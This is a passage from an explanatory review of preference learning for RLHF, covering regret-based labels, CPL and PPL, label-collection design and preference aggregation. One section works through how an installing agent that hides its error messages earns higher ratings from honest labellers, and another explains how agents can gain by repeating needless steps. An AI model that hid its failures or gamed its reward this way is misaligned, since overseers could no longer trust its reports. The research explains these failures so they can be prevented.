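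Knox and colleagues define a *loop* as a segment that starts and ends in the same state. Without discounting, a single loop with a positive total score makes it optimal to continue forever, and errors in only a few states may produce such a loop. If every loop has a negative total score, the best policy ends the run as soon as the other scores allow. That suits a delivery robot but not a robot that should keep patrolling. Stronger discounting weakens both effects.

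To test this, they created 90 tiny grid worlds, in a third of which the best policy never ends the episode. They learned an advantage function in each from 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated regret labels, with or without noise, using segments of one or two steps, for a total of 1,080 runs. Acting greedily on the learned advantage and maximising its total performed equally well in 1,005 runs. The sign of the best loop's total predicted which method would do better in 73 of the other 75. In the remaining two, both methods were close to optimal.

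The errors don't always favour the greedy policy. If the estimate ranks the wrong action first in two neighbouring cells, a greedy robot can get stuck moving between them. A robot that maximises total reward will leave if that loop loses points. Knox and colleagues have not found what determines whether the best loop in a learned function gains or loses points, so a developer can't count on a helpful bias.

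One correction is to subtract the highest action score in each state from every action score in that state, so that the maximum is always 0. In the 90 grid worlds, this removed every difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it could change the best policy if the labels reflected partial return after all, and because a developer who is sure they reflected regret can just have the agent take the highest-scoring action in each state.

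Their preferred remedy, which they had also suggested for partial return, is to include segments that run past the end of the task, where every step has a reward of 0. Including these segments determines the constant. Suppose every optimal step has a score of $c$. A segment with three optimal steps totals $3c$, and a segment that reaches the door on its first step and rests for two totals $c + 0 + 0$. Both have a regret of 0, so labellers choose each half the time. The fit therefore requires $3c = c$, so $c = 0$.

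In 30 grid worlds with three-step segments, training on the advantage as a reward performed poorly without such segments and much better with them. The improvement was statistically significant for every dataset size except the smallest, 300 labels. (A figure caption in the paper attributes these tests to the greedy policy, but the main text and appendix attribute the gain to training on the advantage as a reward.) The best score in each state moved closer to 0, especially with more labels, but did not reach it. Knox and colleagues warn that a bias for or against ending the task often remains.

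This may help explain why the partial return assumption has worked so well in practice. Many researchers also make every episode the same length, so no policy can gain by prolonging the task. However, the experiments give only limited evidence about larger systems. The labels were simulated, and the learner stored a separate number for every action in every cell. A neural network generalises from one state to another, so its errors may form different patterns.

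### Contrastive preference learning

If regret labels contain information about the best actions, an algorithm could learn a policy from them without a reward function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived such a method, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL). Fitting an advantage function first would be awkward, because a neural network can easily produce scores that aren't the optimal advantages of any reward function.

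CPL avoids this by using maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy in this framework has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \quad\text{and so}\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The advantage of an action is therefore the logarithm of its probability, multiplied by α. Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the regret preference model. With $W$ for the segment that the labeller preferred and $L$ for the other one, the loss for one label is

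$$-\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{t \in W} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{t \in L} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

Suppose α and γ are both 1, and the current policy assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to the two actions in the preferred segment and 0.3 and 0.4 to the two in the rejected segment. The products are 0.30 and 0.12, so the model predicts the label with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12) = 71%, and the loss is 0.34. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones.

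Probabilities must add up to 1, which determines the constant that caused the loops. With α at 1, adding 0.5 to every advantage would multiply every probability by 1.65, and the result would no longer be a policy. Any policy that CPL learns is optimal for some reward function. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited regret labels, the learned policy is optimal for the labellers' reward function plus the bonus for variety. Like other methods, CPL requires knowing how the labellers discount the future.

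With limited data, the loss can also fail to discourage a policy from choosing actions that nobody compared. Suppose a state has three actions, and labels compare only the first two and split evenly. A policy that gives those two actions 50% each has a loss of 0.69, and so does one that gives them 10% each and the third action 80%. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum of log-probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the first policy has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43, so training favours the actions in the data.

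"Contrastive Preference Learning" tests its method, CPL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and the labels came from regret estimates by a policy that always succeeded. The main comparison was with P-IQL, a two-stage method that fits a reward under the partial return assumption and then trains a policy on recorded behaviour. Because the labels reflected regret, P-IQL was using an estimated advantage as a reward.

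When the robot received exact positions and each segment appeared in one comparison, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the robot worked from images, the two methods were about equal with sparse comparisons, but with labels on every possible pair, CPL won four tasks and tied one. It trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

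Simulated regret labels favour a method built on regret, such as CPL, so human labels are a harder test. Hejna and colleagues used four sets of simulated walking and hopping data with 100 or 500 human labels each. They trained a model to predict the human labels, then used it to label many more pairs for CPL. The Preference Transformer in the table is also a two-stage method. Higher scores are better.

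| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert mix | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert mix | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the second dataset's labels did not follow regret, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. That would be a mismatch in the opposite direction, since CPL assumes that labels reflect regret and this person would have judged something else. Hejna and colleagues did not test this explanation, and four datasets are too few to separate it from other causes.

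### Policy-labeled preference learning

The optimal advantage of an action assumes that every later action is optimal. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that CPL therefore treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it, and so misinterprets the labels when a dataset mixes segments from good and bad policies, as offline datasets often do.

Suppose turning left leads to 20 points for a skilled robot and nothing for a clumsy one, while turning right leads to 10 points for both. Labellers who take skill into account prefer the left turn for the skilled robot and the right turn for the clumsy one. These labels look contradictory to a learner that has no record of which robot produced each segment. It models the contradiction as chance in the environment and misestimates how likely each segment was under the policy. Cho and colleagues call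 this *likelihood mismatch*.

Their method, PPL, records which policy produced each segment and uses a different definition of regret. The regret of an action becomes the value of the state under the best policy minus the return expected if the robot takes the action and then carries on with its own policy π:

$$V^*(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \underbrace{V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)}_{\text{the action was not the best}} + \underbrace{Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)}_{\text{later actions will not be the best}}$$

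The first part, $-\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, is the regret that CPL uses. Cho and colleagues prove that the second part equals α times the discounted sum of the KL divergences between π and the best policy in the states π visits afterwards. The PPL loss is still logistic, but it compares the two segments' total regret with both parts included. As in CPL, training raises the probability of the preferred actions. It also moves the learned policy towards the whole policy that produced the preferred segment and away from the one that produced the rejected segment.

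Computing the second part exactly would require a new simulated run from every step, so PPL approximates it from the next few steps of the recorded segment. With no lookahead steps, PPL reduces to CPL. When the policy that produced a segment is unknown, PPL assumes a policy that always takes the recorded actions.

Cho and colleagues used the same six robot-arm tasks and simulated labels. One kind of dataset came from policies that succeeded about 50% of the time, and the other mixed these with policies that succeeded 20% of the time. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives these success rates:

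| Data and comparisons | Supervised training on preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill level, every pair | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One skill level, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed skill, every pair | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed skill, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. It had the best average in 14 and P-IQL had the best in nine, so PPL fell short of the consistent superiority the paper claims. Assuming a policy that always takes the recorded actions, instead of using the true policy, reduced performance only slightly when the data came from one skill level, but substantially when it came from two.

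CPL's results here are far below those in its own paper. P-IQL beat it in 23 of the 24 combinations, even though P-IQL makes the mistake CPL was designed to avoid. Cho and colleagues generated the labels with a simpler procedure and acknowledge that these labels may be noisier. The comparison suggests that label quality, and how an algorithm handles label errors, can matter more than choosing the right preference model.

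The experiment also can't show whether human labellers judge the policy behind a segment, because Cho and colleagues took their labels from the value estimates of a single successful policy, and no labeller formed expectations about the robot on screen. If a person judges each action by what a perfect agent could do next, as the original regret model assumes, the robot's skill is irrelevant and the labels contain no contradiction. If the person expects the clumsy robot to stay clumsy, PPL's definition is closer to how they judge.

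### Another reading of chatbot training

Chatbot training usually maximises the score of each answer as if the conversation ended there. If the score is a reward, this is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0, a choice Knox called arbitrary. An answer then gets no credit for making the next exchange go better, even though that can be what makes it good.

If the score is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring answer each time is correct for any discount factor. The code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. In slides on the same work, Knox, Stone and colleagues hypothesise that annotators give regret-based labels and engineers unknowingly apply the regret model.

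Suppose a user tells a chatbot only that a program doesn't work. The chatbot can guess at a fix or ask for the error message. Suppose the guess is worth 3 points immediately and leads to 2 more later, while the question is worth 1 immediately and leads to 6 more. A labeller who rates each reply in isolation prefers the guess by 2 points, and training produces a chatbot that guesses. A labeller who considers the whole conversation prefers the question by 2 points, and the same training produces a chatbot that asks. The reward model fits the labels equally well in both cases and the chatbot scores highly, so the training run doesn't show which kind of chatbot the developer is getting.

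The regret hypothesis would explain why the standard method works, but the evidence for it comes from people who had learned the rules of a small driving game. To judge a chatbot's answer by regret, a labeller must foresee how a stranger will reply. Labellers may be able to do this for a clarifying question but not for advice whose effects appear ten messages later.

The two readings lead to different algorithms once a segment covers several turns. With a discount factor of 0, the partial return model counts only the first answer in a labelled conversation. The regret model adds up the advantages of all the answers, which gives the multi-turn version of the method developers already use. Hejna and colleagues proposed CPL for this purpose in 2023, when they knew of no multi-step preference dataset for language models.

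They also differ if a developer keeps the single-answer labels but adds up the scores over a whole run. This is a natural change for an agent, which takes many steps, such as searches, before it delivers a result. Suppose the learned score for a routine search is 0.2. Fifty needless searches then earn 10 points, so the agent gains by repeating them. The labels don't establish whether a search should raise or lower the total. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would fit them just as well, but each search would then lose 0.1 points and the agent would have a reason to stop too early.

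Knox and colleagues demonstrated this failure only in grid worlds, and in a language model the KL penalty may limit it by penalising long departures from the reference policy. If the labels reflected regret, a developer can avoid relying on the KL penalty by choosing each step by its score alone. If the scores must be summed, the labelled data should include runs that stop at different points, so that the labels show whether another step was worth taking.

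## Collecting labels that answer the intended question

A developer whose labels don't fit the preference model can change either the model or how people produce the labels. The second option means treating label collection as a measurement, in which the question, screen, annotator training, response format and written instructions all affect what the answers measure.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how a person rates a prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues compared harm ratings that the same person had given to two prompts with the same meaning, and found that 16.7% of the pairs differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in more technical language. In a second dataset, an annotator rated an identical exchange, "Hello" followed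 by a stock greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. People have little reason to prefer one greeting to another, but the annotator had to give a number. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers *non-attitudes*, and note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

### Moving people towards a preference model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a developer can get labellers' preferences to follow more closely the preference model that an algorithm assumes. They used the same van delivery game as Knox and colleagues. In each experiment they steered some participants towards one statistic and others towards another, and did not steer a control group.

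**Showing the statistic.** One group saw each clip's partial return on the screen, and another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", without being told to use the numbers. Developers can't do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal. The researchers did it to test whether people could be influenced at all.

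Participants learned to calculate one statistic, practised on pairs of clips with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs without any numbers on the screen. One group learned partial return as the "score so far". The other learned regret through the "biggest possible final score", which is the points in the clip plus the most the van could still earn. Because both clips in a pair started in the same place, the starting value cancelled. The final question also named the statistic, so the results reflect both the training and the new question.

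In another experiment, people learned the statistics in the delivery game but gave their labels in a spaceship game with different points.

Only the question differed between groups. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers added chance to the game with tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so that regret and change in expected return no longer matched. They kept the decision-making question for regret and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for change in expected return.

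The table gives the share of labels predicted correctly by assuming that people always choose the clip with the better target statistic. The p-values come from a separate test of how well the logistic preference model fits the labels. The last column compares the reward functions learned from the labels with those learned from the control group's labels.

| Intervention | Target statistic | People, intervention / control | Labels predicted, control → intervention | Closer fit to target? | Learned reward |
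|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Statistic on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
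| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes, p < 0.05 | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Not significant, p = 0.685 | Better |
| Question only, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Not significant, p = 0.876 | Better |
| Question only, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Not significant, p = 0.412 | Mixed |

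People were easier to move towards partial return than towards regret, partly because the control groups already labelled more in line with regret, which left less room for improvement. Tiredness may be another reason. In the spaceship experiment, people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves worse at working out their statistic (4.6 against 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching regret as a quick intuition instead of a calculation, but haven't tried it.

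In the game of chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" unintentionally brought labels significantly closer to regret, but did not bring them significantly closer to change in expected return. (The main text gives p < 0.05 for the regret result and an appendix gives p < 0.01.) The researchers had voted among themselves to choose the wordings for the earlier question experiment, rejecting candidates such as "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" Their votes predicted participants' responses poorly, so a developer should try a new wording on a few people before paying for thousands of labels.

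### Better labels and a worse reward

Training people on partial return brought their labels much closer to partial return, but an algorithm that assumed partial return learned worse reward functions from these labels than from the control group's. The choice of clips probably explains this. Labels on clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward of every step, and the researchers had generated most clips from random moves, so the van seldom reached its destination early. When they added 50 pairs in which it arrived early, with labels calculated from the true rewards, the algorithm found near-optimal behaviour more often.

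Without the extra pairs, the same algorithm did well on labels from people trained on regret, even though those labels matched its assumption less closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it learned from them an advantage function, which can work as a reward, but they didn't test this. Labels that follow the assumed model perfectly therefore don't help if the clips contain too little information to determine the reward. The paper concludes that all the training-based interventions improved the learned rewards, without accounting for this case.

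### How much weight the experiments bear

Each condition had nine or ten people, except in the first experiment. The researchers counted every label separately in their significance tests, although each person gave about 50, so the results are less certain to hold for a new group of labellers than the tests suggest. They also excluded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the first question experiment. In the training experiment they excluded nine people from the control group, nine from the partial return group and only one from the regret group. These unequal exclusions may explain some of the difference between the groups.

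The comparisons of learned rewards are even weaker evidence, because they rest on reading curves by eye. Training on regret seemed to improve the rewards in the spaceship game, but this could easily be noise, since the training hadn't changed how well regret predicted the labels. The effect of training on partial return is more convincing because it was large and appeared in both games. Changing only the wording had a small effect, and for regret the effect was either absent or the opposite of what was intended.

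The researchers aimed throughout to change how people report a preference without changing the preference itself. That distinction was easy to maintain in a game where they supplied the points, but labellers on a real product bring their own values. The training also told people that the better path was *always* the one with the higher taught score, which goes further than asking them to report a quantity. On a scale where 7 meant "always agreed", people trained on partial return rated their agreement with this claim at 4.2 on average, while people trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. Some of the partial return group were evidently reporting judgements they didn't share.

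A labeller can answer "Which path has the higher score so far?" without giving up any opinion, because it is a question of fact. If developers say that the higher score makes the path better, they are asking a labeller who disagrees to change their mind or keep quiet. Developers can avoid this by naming the quantity in the question, explaining what they will use it for, and leaving room on the form for disagreement. They may still change labellers' preferences by accident. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question.

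### Ratings and comparisons

A form can ask people to compare two answers or to rate each one separately, and the two methods can give different results. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgement for the same answers, using a seven-point scale for the ratings and allowing "equal" in the comparisons. Ratings imply a comparison, since an answer with a 5 should beat one with a 4, but the implied comparison disagreed with the direct one in about 60% of cases, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

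The headline figure makes the conflict look worse than it is. The results for 500 human comparisons break down as follows:

| Ratings against direct comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Equal in both | 13.3% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format. A coarse scale makes ties likely, especially here, where people rated about 80% of answers above 4 out of 7. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both gave a winner.

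Some of this inconsistency would probably occur even if people used the same format twice. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, was 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one uses a majority verdict, but they suggest that much of the inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between people.

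Whether people rate or compare answers can still change what they attend to. For one pair of answers, those comparing them chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating them marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring dense answers and those making comparisons favouring accuracy, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

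The choice of label format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People then judged the selected answers against those from an older OpenAI model. When the judges made comparisons, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the ratings-trained model raised it to 39.2%. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5 percentage points, so training on comparisons no longer appeared better. A developer who trains and tests with the same format could mistake a good fit to that format for better answers.

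Neither ratings nor comparisons are safer in general. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studies language models as judges, notes that separate ratings can miss subtle differences between answers. Comparisons are more prone to favouring an answer for its position or length, though Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers in either format. Comparisons can also form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a cycle. Comparisons suit a reward model that only has to rank answers to the same prompt. Ratings are more useful if the developer also needs to know whether an answer is good enough to send, because even the winner of a comparison may be bad.

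The layout of a comparison also needs care. The survey about self-driving cars in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) avoided terms such as "first", "second", "left" and "right", in case the order influenced the choice. It also required participants to state their confidence and reasons for every pair before moving on. Reasons take time to collect, but they can reveal a misreading that the choice alone would not.

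### Judging before the consequences arrive

A labeller who understands the question may not have the information to answer it. Chatbot labellers usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to rely on what they expect to happen, and the answer they are judging can influence that expectation. If $b(o \mid y)$ is the labeller's belief about outcome $o$ after reading answer $y$, $p(o \mid y)$ is the actual probability and $u(o)$ is what the outcome is worth, then

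$$\text{score the labeller gives} = \sum_o b(o \mid y)\, u(o) \qquad \text{actual worth} = \sum_o p(o \mid y)\, u(o)$$

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a cheap model has a 20% chance of offering it. Buying a suitable set is worth 10 points to the shopper, buying an unsuitable one −10, and buying nothing 0. One answer is that the model has 8K, which leaves the shopper 90% sure and ready to buy. The purchase seems to be worth 9 − 1 = 8 points on average, but is really worth 2 − 8 = −6. The other answer is that the listing doesn't give the resolution, so the shopper buys nothing. A shopper who rates the answers immediately would therefore favour the first by 8 points, even though it leads to a result that is 6 points worse on average.

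In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing the labeller a simulated outcome before they judge, a method called *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. In simulations of three tasks in which a chatbot acts as a consultant, training on hindsight feedback produced advice that served the user significantly better than training on immediate feedback did, and satisfaction remained high. They report that experiments with people supported the result.

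As in the earlier gamble, judging by outcomes can reward luck. Suppose some advice leads to a small gain 95% of the time and a disaster the other 5%. If labellers each see one simulated outcome and judge it carefully, they will prefer the advice to doing nothing about 95% of the time, even if the disaster outweighs all the gains. Showing several outcomes for each answer would help, since the labeller could then weigh the rare disaster against the common gain.

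The simulation also has to cover the consequences that matter. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to the simulator may not capture a long, multi-stage process, and suggest simulations that adapt to the user and the situation. For advice about a career or an illness, a simulated outcome may be little better than the labeller's own guess.

### Judging behaviour that is partly hidden

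People who label the behaviour of an agent that operates a computer may see a log but not the state of the machine. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse an agent that installs software and can run a command that discards error messages. When the log is empty, the labeller has to guess whether something went wrong. Their example is a calculation with seven states and four actions, in which a belief function gives the probability that each possible sequence of events produced a given log. They assume that labellers consider only events that could have produced the log they see.

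A simplified version shows how honest labels can reward concealment. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points, a failed one −5, and leaving the software alone 0. A success always prints a message, but the agent can hide the error after a failure. If the labeller sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure and an 80% chance that the agent didn't try, the expected value is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1, which is higher than the −5 for a visible failure.

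| What happened | What the labeller sees | Actual worth | Worth to the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success message | 5 | 5 |
| Failure, error left visible | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Failure, error hidden | Empty log | −5 | −1 |

About 98% of labels will favour the hidden failure over the visible one. If half of all attempts fail, an agent that hides its errors appears to earn 2 points on average, while one that leaves them visible appears to earn 0. Both actually earn 0, and the first agent's user also has to track down a fault. More labels would only strengthen the evidence for rewarding hidden errors.

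Warning labellers about hidden errors helps only up to a point. If they assumed that every empty log hid a failure, the agent would gain nothing by hiding one, but an agent that had rightly left the software alone would also score −5. Lang and colleagues also allow for the possibility that a labeller may be more suspicious of a log that is empty throughout than of one that shows nothing after a successful first step. The more direct remedy is to show labellers a test of the installed software, so that they don't have to guess.

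### How labellers read the instructions

Labellers have room for judgement when they apply written principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this *alignment discretion* and compares annotators to judges applying abstract rules that conflict. In the paper's example, a user complains of feeling tired. Whether an annotator prefers a reply that sends the user straight to a doctor depends on how much weight the annotator gives to the principle of referring people to experts. Buyl and colleagues developed measures of discretion and applied them to the hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets to reveal which principles annotators had implicitly prioritised. If the developer hasn't ranked the principles, the reward model will learn the labellers' ranking.

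Annotators may also change their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two studies by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, from 2024 and 2025, as evidence that this happens often. Some annotators override their own judgement to teach the system a norm they consider desirable. This is a problem for a developer who wants to predict what users will like, but may be welcome to one who wants to know how a system ought to behave. Developers can make clear which they want by asking either "Which answer would you rather receive?" or "Which answer should the assistant give to people in general?" Hiding the purpose from annotators might reduce the effect, but it would also deny them a say in how their work is used.

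D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. It elicits, filters and combines people's judgements, as a survey does, and determines what the finished system may produce, as moderation does. They find that current procedures fall short of established survey standards, such as *construct validity* (a question measures the concept it claims to measure) and a clear definition of the population whose views the sample should represent. The procedures also embed moderation rules so deeply in the trained model that outsiders struggle to examine them.

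The comparison with moderation is a reason not to write instructions so detailed that labellers have no discretion. Labellers would agree more often, but partly because the developer had already decided what they should say. Detailed instructions are reasonable when the developer wants to enforce a policy and has published it, but misleading if the developer describes the labels as what people prefer. For this reason D'Alonzo and colleagues call for much more disclosure. They analysed OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that such disclosures are too thin for a meaningful assessment of whose views a system reflects. Outsiders can't check the labels either, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data.

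Common practice also gives labellers little help in understanding a question. Slides for a 2026 short course at the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) describe annotators who receive a PDF of instructions and start producing labels immediately, with no feedback and no chance to ask questions. Quality is checked only after the data has been collected. In the delivery game, participants who learned a statistic first labelled two sets of six practice pairs with feedback before the real task. A dozen pairs with explanations would add little to the cost of most labelling projects, and could reveal a misreading before it affected much of the dataset.

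### One objective, two instructions

Suppose a developer wants a programming assistant that leaves users with a working program after as few messages as possible. "Choose the better reply" would be a poor instruction. The lecture slides *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 16 Supervision Engineering* warn that when "better" is undefined, raters apply personal standards and use length and style as stand-ins for quality. They also recommend listing the criteria in order of priority and telling raters what to do when unsure. Both of the following instructions define "better" and let raters answer "can't tell", but they measure different things.

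**Instruction A**

> Read the user's message and both replies. Which reply would be more useful if the conversation ended here? Consider first whether each reply's claims are correct, then how far it takes the user towards a working program. Ignore tone and length. Choose one reply, "equal" or "can't tell".

**Instruction B**

> Read the user's message and both replies. Which reply makes the user more likely to have a working program within five more messages? Assume that the user answers questions honestly and tries each suggestion once. Give credit for a question only if its answer could change what to do next. Ignore tone and length. Choose one reply, "equal" or "can't tell".

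In the earlier example, a user says only that a program doesn't work. Guessing at a fix was worth 2 points more than asking for the error message if the conversation ended there, and 2 points less over the whole conversation. About 88% of labellers would therefore choose the guess under instruction A, and the same share would choose the question under instruction B.

Under instruction A, labellers judge each reply by its partial return alone, which would suit a service that sends one automatic email and never hears back. Under instruction B, they also count the value of the position in which the reply leaves the user. Because both replies answer the same message, this gives the same ranking as regret, provided that labellers forecast the rest of the conversation correctly and the assistant makes good use of it. The sentence about the user's behaviour gives labellers a common forecast. Without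 it, one might imagine a patient user and another an impatient one, and they would be answering different questions.

Nobody has tested these two wordings, and the delivery game suggests that wording alone may not change people's choices much. The developer could give each instruction to a separate group of labellers and show both groups the same pairs, including many in which one reply asks a question. If both groups choose the same replies, the labellers probably need to practise with feedback or see how some of the conversations continued.

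The two sets of labels will look identical in the database, so the developer should store the instruction with each label. Scores learned under instruction B already account for the later messages, so adding them up over a conversation would count the same progress more than once.

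## Combining several criteria and many people into one objective

Labellers who read an instruction the same way can still disagree because they want different things. An instruction can also ask for qualities that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Two-stage RLHF turns all of these judgements into one score per answer, even when no single score fits them.

### What a single score assumes

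Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's labels assumes that A is better than B by the same amount for every labeller. It also assumes that preferences are *transitive*, meaning people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C, and that the chance of a label depends only on the gap between the two scores. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the model predicts that people choose A over C 88% of the time. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, cite experimental evidence that real preferences often break such assumptions.

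Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 units and the other 40% prefer B by 10.

| | Gap, A over B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, 60% of people | +2 | 88.1% |
| Minority, 40% of people | −10 | 0.005% |
| Pooled labels | +0.11 (fitted) | 52.8% |
| Average utility | −2.8 | |

B is better on average by 2.8 units, but the fitted reward slightly favours A because the logistic curve flattens out. If the minority preferred B by only 3 units, the averages would tie and people would choose A 54.7% of the time. Raising the minority's preference from 3 units to 10 lowers that figure by only two percentage points, and raising it further has almost no effect.

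Although the fitted gap is small, a light KL penalty lets it have a large effect on the policy. With β = 0.02, a policy that started with a 50/50 split between the two answers ends up giving A 99.7% of the time.

The same numbers could apply to a single user and many prompts. A new model that is 2 units better than the old one on 60% of prompts and 10 units worse on the other 40% would win 52.8% of comparisons.

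### Pooled labels and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the labeller was and which criterion they applied. They prove that with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the others in the pool. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival that a voter ranks below them.

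With only two answers, the Borda winner is the one with more votes. With three or more, the order of A and B can depend on what else the labellers saw. Suppose they also compare an answer C, with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 60% | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| Minority, 40% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average utility | 1.2 | 4 | −1 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 57% | 73% | 20% |

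Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but the fitted reward now puts B first, because B beats C far more often than A does. The extra answer happens to bring the reward into line with average utility, but a different one could have moved it out of line.

Borda counts also give labellers a reason to lie. If everyone in the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 43% and A would come first, which is what the majority wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers who understand this could steer a deployed system.

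Pooling is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer's utility, because the fitted reward then ranks answers by average utility. This condition describes careless labelling better than real disagreement. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a college admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, so training removes it, even though poorer students need it to work out how to pay for college.

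The paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited labels on every pair. Numerical ratings do better in principle, because ordinary regression on them converges to the average. But the ratings must measure utility on a common scale, and people's ratings of the same text can vary widely.

### How much average utility can be lost

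Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. In their model, each user assigns every answer $x$ a utility $u(x)$ between 0 and 1, and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\kappa$ sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. To measure a method's *distortion*, they divide the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach by the average utility of the policy the method produces. They take this ratio for the population where it is largest, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

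If each user gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

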